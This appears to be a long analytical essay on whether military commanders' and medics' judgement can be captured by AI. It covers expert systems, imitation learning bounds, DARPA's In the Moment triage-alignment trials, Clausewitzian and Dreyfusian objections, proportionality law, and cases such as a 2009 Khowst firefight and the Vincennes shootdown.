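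The most impressive military example is TacAir-Soar, which researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere developed in the 1990s to fly simulated aircraft in training exercises. They took its rules largely from people with air combat experience. Some rules proposed what the simulated pilot might do next, and others ranked the proposals. The highest-ranked proposal either produced an action directly or became a goal with smaller steps. The program therefore kept track of each manoeuvre's purpose and could abandon the manoeuvre when new orders arrived. In a 48-hour exercise in 1997, TacAir-Soar flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft, on more than 700 missions.

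By the end of the decade it had over 5,000 rules. That was manageable for a job that air forces had already codified in great detail, in a simulator where radar contacts arrived as clean data. A platoon commander works with less codified procedures and messier information.

Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, was already calling knowledge acquisition its bottleneck in the late 1970s. A computer could apply thousands of rules almost instantly, but an engineer and an expert might need months to agree on a few hundred. Klein and MacGregor point out that engineers must gather this knowledge afresh for each new subject. The most senior experts are often too busy for long interviews, and some of the best dislike talking about their work.

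The number of rules can also grow quickly as factors are added. In *Decision Support Systems Using Intelligent Paradigms*, Tran, Jain and Abraham used cognitive task analysis to design an aid for a mission commander who has to choose which fighter should intercept a hostile aircraft. They considered only four factors (fuel, weapons, time to intercept and danger), each at three levels. A rule for every combination would require 3⁴ = 81 rules, and ten factors would require 59,049. An engineer can write broader rules that cover many combinations, but then has to ask the expert about the exceptions.

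Tran and colleagues also print a sample of the expert knowledge they started from. In its eleven cases, every factor improves together, from a fighter with no fuel or weapons and an hour's flight ahead of it to one with plenty of both and a minute's flight left. Neither extreme requires an expert to judge. The hard cases are mixed, such as a nearby fighter that is low on fuel, and the sample includes none of them.

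Klein and MacGregor doubted that a longer list would solve the problem. They compared expertise to fluency in a language, which nobody can explain by adding up rules of pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary. On one project, their sponsor was considering an expert system. Klein and MacGregor provided a few short accounts of how the experts, who were data analysts, actually worked, and the sponsor dropped the idea after reading them.

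Language models have removed part of this bottleneck, because they can use an interview transcript without anyone first turning its sentences into formal rules. People still have to find the right expert, choose the incident and ask good questions.

### Watching experts

In imitation learning, engineers record the situations an expert faced and what the expert did in each, and then train a system to make the same choices. Training searches for the policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation, with the lowest average loss:

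L(π) = E[ ℓ(s, π) ], averaged over the situations s that the expert met

In the simplest version, ℓ is 1 when the policy's action differs from the expert's and 0 when they match, so L is an error rate. Engineers usually train on a smoother loss, such as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's action. Pretraining lowers the same quantity for the next token. Neither loss requires the expert to explain their decisions.

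But the average covers only situations that the expert met. Suppose a system learns to route convoys from the records of a very good transport officer. She hardly ever sent a convoy down a lane too narrow to turn round in, so her records contain almost no examples of what to do there. Sooner or later the system will send a convoy down such a lane, and the lack of examples will make it more likely to make another mistake.

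Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic result on how these errors compound. Let T be the number of steps, ε the system's error rate in the expert's situations, and J the expected total cost of a whole run, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

J(system) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

With an error rate of 1% over 50 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 50² × 0.01 = 25, half the maximum cost of a run. A system can reach this worst case. If it gets the first step wrong half the time and every later step right, its average error rate is 1%. If a wrong first step ruins the rest of the run, half of the runs cost 50, and the average is 25. If the system is equally likely to err at each step, and the first error still ruins everything after it, the average is about 11.

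Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, is to let the system act and make its own mistakes while an expert states the right action in each situation it gets into. Engineers add these answers to the training data, retrain the system and repeat the process. The convoy system would then have examples of what to do in the narrow lane. The researchers tested the method by teaching a program to steer in a racing game with a human player as the expert, and it did better than earlier methods. The bound becomes

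J(system) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in situations the system itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If u is 1, the main term is 1 × 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. The constant does not grow with the number of steps, but it could be larger than 0.5.

The fall from 25 to the order of 0.5 depends on assumptions that may not hold in war. One is that an expert could recover from the system's mistakes. A player who takes a wrong turn in a racing game loses a few seconds, but nobody can take back a shot fired at a family car. If a single action can ruin the whole run, u may be as large as 50, which brings the bound back to 25. The calculation also assumes a 1% error rate in both cases, although the situations the system gets into may be harder to learn than the expert's. The guarantee for DAgger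 requires a mathematically convenient loss function and unlimited practice runs in each round, and the number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT. An expert has to be available throughout. Simulators can provide the practice if what the system learns there carries over to the field.

The contrast is also less fundamental than it once seemed. In 2024, Dylan Foster and colleagues showed that under some conditions a system that only copies records, trained on the logarithmic loss, can keep its error from growing with the square of T. The formula should therefore not deter anyone from using records, although the convoy system would still have few examples of the narrow lane.

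A more basic problem for military decisions is that the records seldom describe the situation. A system trained on the lieutenant's brief log entry could learn only that she stops cars. A camera would also record the low sun and the swaying car, but somebody would have to ask her which of the many things in view she was responding to.

### Matching a system to one medic

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme In the Moment combines asking experts with watching them, and applies both methods to decisions on which experts disagree. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) announced the research teams and described a first phase on triage (deciding which of the wounded to treat first) in small military units. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a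 difficult decision to the system. The programme's hypothesis is that people will delegate more readily to a system that weighs things as they do.

Researchers on the programme describe a person by decision-maker attributes, which are measured tendencies in how someone decides. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, began with six, which they chose from earlier research and from interviews with triage experts, and wrote 62 scenarios to test them. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe the later trials, which used four:

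| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How much weight the medic gives to a patient's moral responsibility for what happened |
| Affiliation focus | How much the medic favours patients with closer ties to their own unit |
| Personal safety | How much the medic puts their own safety first when there is danger |
| Search or stay | How ready the medic is to leave current patients and look for others after a mass-casualty incident |

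To match a system to a particular medic, the researchers first give the medic a series of written dilemmas and turn the choices into a score on each attribute. These scores are the target. When a new case comes up, the language model doesn't choose between the options. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, explain that it rates each option on each attribute, using a definition of the attribute and five similar cases as examples, and writes down its reasoning before each rating. An ordinary calculation then picks the option whose ratings lie nearest to the target. For two attributes, merit (m) and affiliation (a), the distance from a medic's scores m₀ and a₀ is

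d = √[ (m − m₀)² + (a − a₀)² ]

In a hypothetical case, two soldiers have similar injuries after a road accident. One is from the medic's own unit and caused the accident by speeding, and the other is a stranger he hit. Treating the driver first might rate 0.1 for merit and 0.9 for affiliation, and treating the stranger first might rate 0.9 and 0.1. If the medic scores 0.3 for merit and 0.8 for affiliation, the distances from the medic's scores to these two options are 0.22 and 0.92, so the system chooses the closer option and treats the driver first. If the medic scores 0.8 and 0.3 instead, the distances are reversed and the system treats the stranger first.

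Adams and colleagues tested this method on general moral questions and on ratings of chatbot answers, not on triage. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, published by their employer, Kitware, describes using the same approach for triage as part of In the Moment. Hu and colleagues used a simpler method on their triage scenarios, instructing the model to decide like someone high or low in an attribute. Their best model, a version of Llama 2, picked the matching option about half the time when given no target. With these instructions and repeated sampling, it did so 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones. A Falcon model hardly improved. These were small models from 2023, and the researchers had deliberately made the link between options and attributes obvious, so the figures show mainly that this kind of steering is possible.

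*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example of how steering can change who is treated first. A thief and the person who tried to stop him are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are worse. The baseline system, which has no target, treats the thief first because of his injuries. The system steered to weigh moral desert treats the other person first because they have more "moral merit".

### The trial with military medics

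For their main trial, McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division. Most were combat medics, and the rest included nurses, paramedics and physician assistants. The analysis covers 64 of the 75. Each participant answered the dilemmas, and the researchers chose the available targets closest to and furthest from that person's scores. The participant then saw decisions from an aligned system, a misaligned one and the baseline, and rated how much they trusted each.

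The aligned system's decisions were significantly closer to the target than the baseline's on all four attributes. Alignment also predicted trust, with a correlation of 0.22 when the systems differed on a single attribute and 0.23 when they differed on several. When participants had to choose which system they would delegate to, they chose the aligned one over the baseline 85% of the time. According to Kitware, the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, aimed to raise that preference from 60% to 85%.

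The 85% looks much stronger than the correlation of 0.22, which means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The rest came from other factors, such as how generous each person was with high ratings. The two results are compatible because even a small preference shows up in a forced choice if it is consistent. But people making a forced choice can't refuse both systems, as a medic in the field could.

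A study of civilians suggests that many would refuse to let an AI act for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people three AI advisers that matched their values in different ways, and let them decline all three for new tasks. Participants declined all three in 12% of choices when they would only consult the adviser, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. These percentages may not apply to soldiers, because the dilemmas were about everyday matters such as promotions and birthday parties, and soldiers are more used to delegating. The study also found a difference between matching someone's decision and matching their reasons. When participants were only choosing whom to consult, their most common choice (40%) was an adviser that argued from their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured.

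The bigger limitation is that McVay and colleagues measured agreement and trust, but not whether more patients would have lived. Neither agreement nor trust shows that a system's decisions are right. A medic who favours their own unit too much will tend to trust a system that does the same, and may check it less carefully because it agrees with them.

DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the programme deals with difficult decisions on which experts often disagree, not tasks with a clear right or wrong answer. It defines an attribute as something that shapes an expert's decision "outside of their competence and expertise". DARPA's *SBIR*, a call for related research, refers to domains in which "no right answer exists". If two good medics would choose differently between two patients with the same injuries, it makes little sense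 to ask which medic a system should match to be correct.

That is a good answer for real ties, and McVay and colleagues have evidence that the attributes reflect more than how people fill in forms. Responses to the written dilemmas predicted what participants did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients and how they reacted to a threat. But the thief and the person who tried to stop him were not tied, because the thief was more badly hurt. For wounded troops, the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who gets treatment first. The distance formula does not include injury severity unless the developers make it one of the attributes. Someone therefore has to use ordinary medical judgement, before the formula runs, to recognise whether experts may legitimately differ on a case.

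Four attributes are also a small part of what an experienced medic knows. They don't help anybody notice that a quiet patient is bleeding internally, and under DARPA's definition they aren't meant to. DARPA says it has no fixed list, so researchers may add others, but so far the programme has shown that it can transfer a set of priorities. The ability to notice what is important, which Klein's interviews were mostly about, has to come from somewhere else. This matters more in the programme's second phase, which adds cyber defence. Kitware describes that phase as aiming at "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which the system would decide without a person approving each choice.

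### Which expert to copy

Even if experts are reliable, an engineer has to choose which ones to copy. Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of service, the usual guides, don't always reflect skill, and that experts may avoid contradicting one another in public. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, physicians described overlapping but different criteria for triage decisions, and several said that parts of the job can't be reduced to a checklist.

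Combining everybody's decisions still requires a choice between experts. If half of the recorded commanders went round a hill to the left and half to the right, a system that averages their headings will go over it. If half the medics score 0.9 on merit focus and half score 0.1, a target of 0.5 describes none of them. Campbell and colleagues could merge six surgeons' accounts into one standard because the surgeons were describing the same operation and could correct the result together. Merging works less well when the experts disagree about what matters.

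In the Moment matches a system to one person at a time rather than to an average. In the American trial, that was the person who would delegate to the system. A British trial used the programme's methods in October 2025 at bases in Colchester and Brize Norton. Participants reviewed decisions they thought another medic had made, and learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Dstl, a British defence laboratory, described the trial in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* in March 2026 but gave no results.

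Dstl hopes that an experienced medic's principles could one day guide other practitioners through such a system, helping them treat more wounded people more quickly. But the American results suggest that medics trust systems more when the systems' priorities match their own. A nervous new medic who puts personal safety first may be least willing to trust a system based on a veteran's principles in the situations where the veteran would do better.

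## The case that command judgement cannot be transferred

Many officers, philosophers and lawyers think that no record captures enough of an officer's judgement for a machine to learn it. People who train systems on doctrine and people who train them on experts' decisions both assume that some record does, though they disagree about which material is best. The critics argue that a record preserves what judgement produced on one occasion, such as an order or a log entry, and that a system could reproduce thousands of these without being able to decide the next case well. Their reasons differ, and someone can accept the legal ones while rejecting the philosophical ones.

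### Coup d'œil

Soldiers who argue that command judgement cannot be transferred usually start with *On War*, by the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz, published in 1832. Clausewitz estimated that uncertainty hides three quarters of what a commander has to reckon with. New facts that arrive during the action often add to the commander's doubts instead of settling them. A commander therefore needs *coup d'œil* (French for a glance), by which Clausewitz meant "the rapid discovery of a truth" that an ordinary mind would miss or would reach only after long reflection. The commander also needs resolution, the courage to act on that insight and answer for the result.

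Earlier writers had tried to supply a method instead. One of them reduced strategy to the angle between an army and its supply base. Clausewitz called the result useless, because such writers calculated with fixed quantities when everything in war varies, and they ignored the enemy's reactions. A theory can cover only classes of cases, and a commander always faces a particular one. Theory should therefore educate future commanders "but not accompany" them into battle, as a good tutor doesn't lead a pupil by the hand for life. An architect can work out the strength of a pier almost mechanically, with somebody else's formula. War changes too fast for a commander to work that way, so the knowledge has to become part of the person. On this view, training a model on eight thousand manuals gives it theory but not the judgement needed to command.

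Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that officers acquire coup d'œil by repeatedly judging for themselves on incomplete facts, and that a headquarters that leaves the judging to software gives them fewer chances to do so. Commands that all use similar models may also lose the variety of viewpoints that lets somebody notice an enemy doing something new. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat set aside whether a machine might give better advice in a particular case. How quickly officers would lose the skill is an empirical question, but the loss would also hurt the builders of these systems, because methods such as DAgger need experts to correct the system, and a force that stopped developing experts would eventually have none.

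One reply is that people also learn poorly from war. Gerras and Hill (2025), who teach at the US Army War College, find that war rarely meets Kahneman's conditions for trusting intuition. Feedback is poor, and an officer who makes a bad mistake may not live to learn from it. A machine can survive its mistakes more easily. They also cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that crude statistical formulas predicted patients' outcomes at least as well as experienced clinicians did. Gerras and Hill treat human superiority as a theory to test, and judge a system by what it achieves, whether or not it works as a person would.

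Nobody should assume that commanders' judgement is superior, but poor feedback is a problem for machines too. Meehl's formulas relied on patient files with recorded outcomes, and no comparable files exist for wars. A system can train on a million simulated battles, but it will learn whatever the simulator rewards, including tactics that work only because of the simulator's mistakes.

Clausewitz's account of command leaves more room for machines than people who quote him tend to allow. He thought that some effects on morale, such as those of a surprise or a flank attack, recur often enough to be established by experience, and a model could learn about these from campaign histories. Rapin, in *Clausewitzian Coup d'Oeil*, argues that by coup d'œil Clausewitz meant an extraordinary intuition, distinct from ordinary good judgement. If so, most officers lack it too, and a machine's lack of it is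 a weak reason to prefer them. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, described something more modest to Breaking Defense (2021). He thought that coup d'œil came from understanding both sides' capabilities and imagining the result of each move, and that AI could do these things without turning everybody into a Napoleon.

Hunter and Bowen, in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, think the obstacle is logical, so more data and computing power would not remove it. Machine learning is inductive, meaning it generalises from past cases. Command, they argue, requires abduction, which means coming up with a possible explanation for the facts at hand, as Klein's fire commanders did when a fire behaved oddly.

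This is a better description of how training works than of what a trained model can do. A current model asked why a program crashes will propose a cause that fits the error message, test it, and try another if the test fails. Explaining why the enemy's guns have gone quiet is much harder, because the enemy may want the silence to mislead and there may be no safe way to test a guess. But a human commander faces the same difficulty, since it comes from the evidence.

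### Skill without rules

From the 1960s until his death in 2017, the Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research for its belief that intelligence consists in applying formal rules to symbols. He argued that rules for picking out the relevant facts lead to the same regress that Ryle had described, and that people escape it because they have bodies and have spent their lives in a shared world, which gives them a sense of what is relevant. In Shakeri's summary (*The Metaphysics We Train*, 2026), the mind "zeros in" on what matters without counting through the alternatives.

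The US Air Force funded an early account of how people become experts. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described how people move from following rules to relying on experience. A novice applies rules that ignore context, like a learner driver who changes gear at a set speed. An expert sees what to do and does it, which Hubert later called skilled coping. The brothers told a story about Air Force instructors who taught students a fixed order for scanning the instruments. When psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes in a simulator, they found that the instructors didn't follow that order themselves.

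If this is right, an interviewer who asks experts for their rules may get the rules they learned as beginners. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What artificial experts can and cannot do*, concluded that expert systems built from rules could not match the experts. Their conclusion was too strong for narrow subjects, as MYCIN had shown, but it explains fairly well why the method didn't spread to messier ones.

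Today's models learn from examples what to attend to, rather than following written rules. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) therefore uses an argument much like Dreyfus's in favour of learned systems. Its example is Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese text who guides his knife through the gaps between the bones. A list of if-then rules for his work would never be complete, but robots have made progress on comparable tasks by imitation and by trial and error. If skill can't be reduced to rules, that counts against expert systems and in favour of methods that don't need rules.

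The Dreyfus brothers had seen this possibility by 1992. They thought the remaining problem was to make a network generalise as people do, and they illustrated it with a story about an army experiment. The story is probably a legend, as nobody has traced the experiment. In it, researchers trained a network to tell photographs of a forest with tanks from photographs of the forest alone. The network did very well on the original photographs but failed on new ones. The original photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. Researchers have since documented the same kind of error in systems that read X-rays. Larger models trained on more varied data make fewer such errors, but an enemy has a strong incentive to look for those that remain.

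Shakeri grants that the engineering has succeeded. He argues that a model can handle uncertainty, for instance by giving 60% to one reading of a situation and 40% to another, but cannot handle what he calls ambiguity, where somebody has to commit to a choice that no probability settles, because it has nothing at stake. Committing in this way is close to what Clausewitz called resolution. Shakeri's argument is doubtful as a claim about behaviour, since developers can set the confidence at which a system acts, waits or calls for a person. Having something at stake also doesn't always improve a decision. The lieutenant at the checkpoint, for example, worried about her gunner because he was frightened for his life. Shakeri's point is more persuasive as a claim about who can answer for a choice than about who chooses well.

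Collins's argument about communities also holds for systems that learn rather than follow rules, because people keep up with changing habits partly through other people's corrections. If the lieutenant misreads a flash of headlights, her interpreter will correct her. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further and places meaning and accountability wholly on the human side, because taking part in a "language game" (Wittgenstein's term for speech as part of a shared activity) requires it. That may be true, but it doesn't help predict how often a system will misread a driver.

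Collins also produced some of the better evidence that a person can learn a great deal about a field through talk alone. In 2006, he and a physicist answered the same written questions about gravitational waves, a field he had followed for decades as a sociologist without working in it. Nine specialists tried to pick out the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins. He could not have run the detector, however, and he had learned by talking with physicists who could correct him. A language model learns from talk mostly as text, and after training it gets no corrections from the town where it is working unless someone arranges them.

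### Weighing lives against military advantage

Some legal objections would remain even if a machine perceived everything correctly, but the rule of distinction depends largely on perception. It requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to attack only combatants and military objects. Attackers must also spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Critics quoted in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) doubt that machines can recognise the subtle cues these judgements require. Testers could measure how often a system gets such cases wrong, at least in conditions they can stage.

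Recognising a lawful target doesn't settle whether to fire. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In Afghanistan, a little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. Scharre and his team did not target her, though a machine programmed to kill might lawfully have done so.

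Proportionality also requires a judgement of value. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker must judge this beforehand, so a court considers what the attacker could have known, not how many people died. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal's prosecutor noted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh civilian harm against military advantage differently. It suggested using the values of the "reasonable military commander". Three years later, the tribunal asked a similar question, namely what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. The law thus uses an experienced person's judgement as its standard, which is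 why some lawyers think this judgement cannot be handed to software.

A programmer would want a test of roughly this form:

attack only if H ≤ k × A

Here H is the expected harm to civilians, A is the military advantage, and k is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Armed forces already estimate H, often with software. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike that planners expected to kill more than about 30 civilians needed the defence secretary's approval, but exceeding that number changed who had to make the judgement, not whether the strike was lawful. A is harder to estimate. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal the day before an enemy brigade has to cross it and almost nothing the day after. A also depends on what the commander plans to do next. No treaty gives a value for k, and many lawyers deny that there could be one, because lives and military advantage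 have no common unit.

Another danger is that people will measure whatever is easy to count. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, recalls the "body count" in Vietnam, where US defence secretary Robert McNamara's department treated enemy dead as a measure of progress. A system that scored military advantage by the number of vehicles destroyed would risk a similar mistake.

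However, commanders who weigh harm against advantage do reach decisions, and those decisions imply a range for k. Engineers could try to learn that range from enough cases, but the experts don't agree. In an experiment that Daniel Statman and colleagues published in 2020, military officers and academic specialists judged hypothetical attacks and varied widely in what they considered excessive. A system trained on such answers would have no settled standard to learn. The finding is also a problem for people who want to keep the decision human, because it means that civilians' protection depends a good deal on which reasonable commander makes the decision.

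Software could still help with part of the task without a value for k. Devitt imagines a child walking into a target building when the missile is already in flight. An ordinary missile would kill the child, and people would call it a terrible accident. A missile that could recognise the change and abort would only be checking whether the facts behind the commander's decision still held. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, expects autonomous weapons with suitable controls to improve compliance with the law. That is plausible for a function that can only call off an attack, but less so for one that can start an attack, because the machine then has to do the original weighing itself.

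Heller (2023) thinks that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well, when real soldiers are often tired, frightened or angry. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that giving a machine a role people had understood to rest on human judgement needs its own moral justification, whether or not the machine decides as a person does. This seems right, though fewer civilian deaths would be a strong candidate.

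### A ridgeline in Khowst

Ray Ramos was a real soldier of the kind Heller describes, with more experience and better support than most. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts a twenty-seven-hour firefight that his platoon of US Army Rangers fought in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours in, they had climbed from seven thousand feet to ten thousand and had taken casualties. Smoke from a burning ammunition store was drifting up the ridge, and Ramos could hear unease in his squad leaders' voices.

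Radio intercepts showed that the enemy was following the patrol and closing in. Ramos's snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Because all his information agreed, he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place, wounding two Rangers, one with a gunshot and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

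Ramos writes that a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. He objects to letting the machine "make the call, not just inform it". In close combat on the ground, a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from context, behaviour and social cues. A computer compares pixels with learned patterns and produces probabilities. Ramos regards this as a structural limit that more data will not remove.

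But human judgement also failed in his story, despite every advantage he could have asked for, so the story can't show that a machine would have done worse. He describes what computers do accurately enough, but the eye and brain would sound just as unpromising if described in terms of nerve impulses. The important measure is how often a human and a machine each misjudge a child, and one engagement can't establish that.

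The story does show how misleading agreement can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of an enemy being in a given place are 1 to 4, and that each of three reports is five times as likely if the enemy is there as if he isn't. If the reports are independent, the odds become

(1/4) × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 31 to 1

which is a probability of about 97%. But men who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are readier to see an enemy. If the second and third reports merely echo the first, the odds are only (1/4) × 5, or 1.25 to 1, which is about 56%. An officer under fire can't easily tell which of these cases he is in. A machine that treated the reports as independent would be just as wrong, and more precise about it. Nor would it have found a contradiction among reports that all agreed. To have helped Ramos, it would have needed information he lacked, such as a reliable plot of where every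 Ranger was.

His immediate acceptance of responsibility is harder for a system to match. A developer can log which sensor caused a system's error, but the system can't answer to a commander for two wounded men. That is a reason to have a person decide, even when the person is no more accurate than the system.

### Open sea and city street

Ramos concedes that weapons which select and engage targets by themselves may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. These places contain fewer kinds of object, which differ in ways that sensors can measure. In a ruined street, by contrast, civilians move unpredictably among burned-out cars, and the enemy tries to look like civilians.

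The history of autonomous weapons fits this distinction. CNAS (2021) traces the first mass-produced American example to May 1943, when aircraft began dropping a torpedo that steered towards the sound of German submarines, a task that required no understanding of submariners. Autonomous functions next spread through air defence. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) identifies the urgent change as modern AI's spread from such bounded uses to a much wider range of settings. A good record at sea is therefore weak evidence of how autonomous weapons would perform in a town.

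The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* concludes that the objection from judgement has force only where it is hard to tell targets from bystanders. Commanders already set how freely their units may fire according to the mission, the threat and the surroundings, and they could do the same for machines. This fits Deveraux's (2026) argument, in a US Army War College monograph, that policy should look for human judgement throughout the engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after switching a weapon on. The commander then judges whether a particular stretch of water or street is simple enough for the machine. That decision still takes demanding expert judgement, but the commander can often make it with more time and better advice than Ramos had.

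Ramos and Clausewitz both distrust calculation, but they disagree about decisions in the lower ranks. Clausewitz thought these were the easiest because the facts are mostly in plain view, whereas Ramos thinks a platoon leader's decisions are among the last a machine should take. The armies Clausewitz knew, however, mostly wore uniforms and fought in fields, which made soldiers easier to identify. The risk of misidentifying the people in view seems to be a better guide than rank to what a machine could handle.

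Conditions at sea or in the air can also become complicated. In July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing along a scheduled route, and the ship's computers recorded the climb. Members of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported a fighter descending towards them.

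## The case for surpassing experts instead of copying them

The crew of the *Vincennes* were trained and had good equipment, but they misjudged whether the airliner was climbing even though their equipment had it right. People who think expert judgement is the wrong target have cases like this in mind. Experts are slow, contradict themselves and one another, and are sometimes disastrously mistaken, and a system that copied them perfectly would copy those faults too. On this view, engineers should define a good result and let a machine find its own way to achieve it, even one that no officer would have thought of.

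### Inconsistent experts

Some of the best evidence of expert inconsistency comes from clinical psychology. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's own judgements, weighting the test's 11 scales as that clinician seemed to weight them. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they modelled.

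The explanation is noise. A clinician may judge the same profile differently on Monday and on Friday, whereas the formula gives the same answer both times. Suppose a clinician's ratings have a correlation of r with the truth, and a share n of their variation is random. Removing the random part raises the correlation to

r / √(1 − n)

If an expert's judgements have a correlation of 0.3 with actual outcomes, and 36% of the variance in those judgements is random noise, removing the noise raises the correlation to 0.375. A system trained on an officer's decisions might improve on the officer in the same way, but it would keep any mistake the officer makes consistently.

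Kahneman made that sort of mistake as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt he knew each candidate and could tell how well they would do in combat. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

### Where officers can learn from experience

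None of this shows that experts are poor judges in general. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that researchers agree expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions. Kahneman and Klein identify those conditions as a predictable environment and long practice with prompt feedback.

An environment can be regular and still uncertain. In poker, skilled players lose many hands but win more often than weak ones. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same class, which seems right for a dogfight but seems to overstate how regular a whole war is. They also cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Campaign plans usually depend on forecasts of that kind.

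Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century physician was often right about which patients would develop typhoid, but he checked his hunches by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, and so gave them the disease. A patrol commander who treats a quiet village as hostile may likewise make it hostile within a month, which would seem to confirm the original judgement.

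Most professionals, including those in the military, are skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others. In a 1992 review, James Shanteau found expertise among test pilots and photo interpreters, poor performance among intelligence analysts, and both among nurses and physicians.

| Work | Where people can learn | Where they mostly cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Close-range air combat | Repeated practice fights, with recordings and a prompt debrief | Fights against an enemy who has kept some methods secret |
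| Triage | Emergency work in which a patient's condition soon confirms or corrects a first impression | Mass-casualty incidents, which are rare, and patients whose later progress the medic never hears about |
| Fire support (artillery and air strikes for troops on the ground) | Whether the rounds landed where the crew intended | Who was in the building, and how the strike changed opinion in the town |
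| Campaign planning | Movement, supply and staff procedure, which exercises test fairly well | Whether a different plan would have won the war |

Triage has the further difficulty that good medics disagree about some priorities, so part of the job has no agreed answer to learn.

The best-known example of such practice improving results comes from air combat. In 1969, after disappointing results over Vietnam, the US Navy opened the school known as Topgun, where instructors flew as the enemy and then reviewed each fight with the students. Navy crews had shot down two or three aircraft for each one they lost in air combat before the school opened, and shot down about twelve for each loss in the last years of the war. These ratios are based on small numbers of aircraft, and other things changed too, but the US Air Force, which had no such school at the time, improved much less.

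Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to clearly beat people when cues are weak, because people miss them or use them inconsistently, and when cues are very strong, because people do nearly perfectly until their attention lapses. But building an algorithm requires a body of similar cases, a measurable result, the right list of variables, and conditions that don't change too fast, and campaign planning has few of these.

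### Learning without examples

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so as to collect more reward in future. It searches for the policy π with the highest expected total:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Imitation learning scores a policy by how much its choices differ from an expert's, but this formula doesn't include the expert's choices.

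The most famous result of this approach is the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators at first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo had learned from records of human games and then improved by playing itself. A successor that learned only by playing itself beat that version 100 games to none. Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* considers what such a move means for commanders, who might one day receive similarly strange advice. However, Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so its players could eventually see that the move was good.

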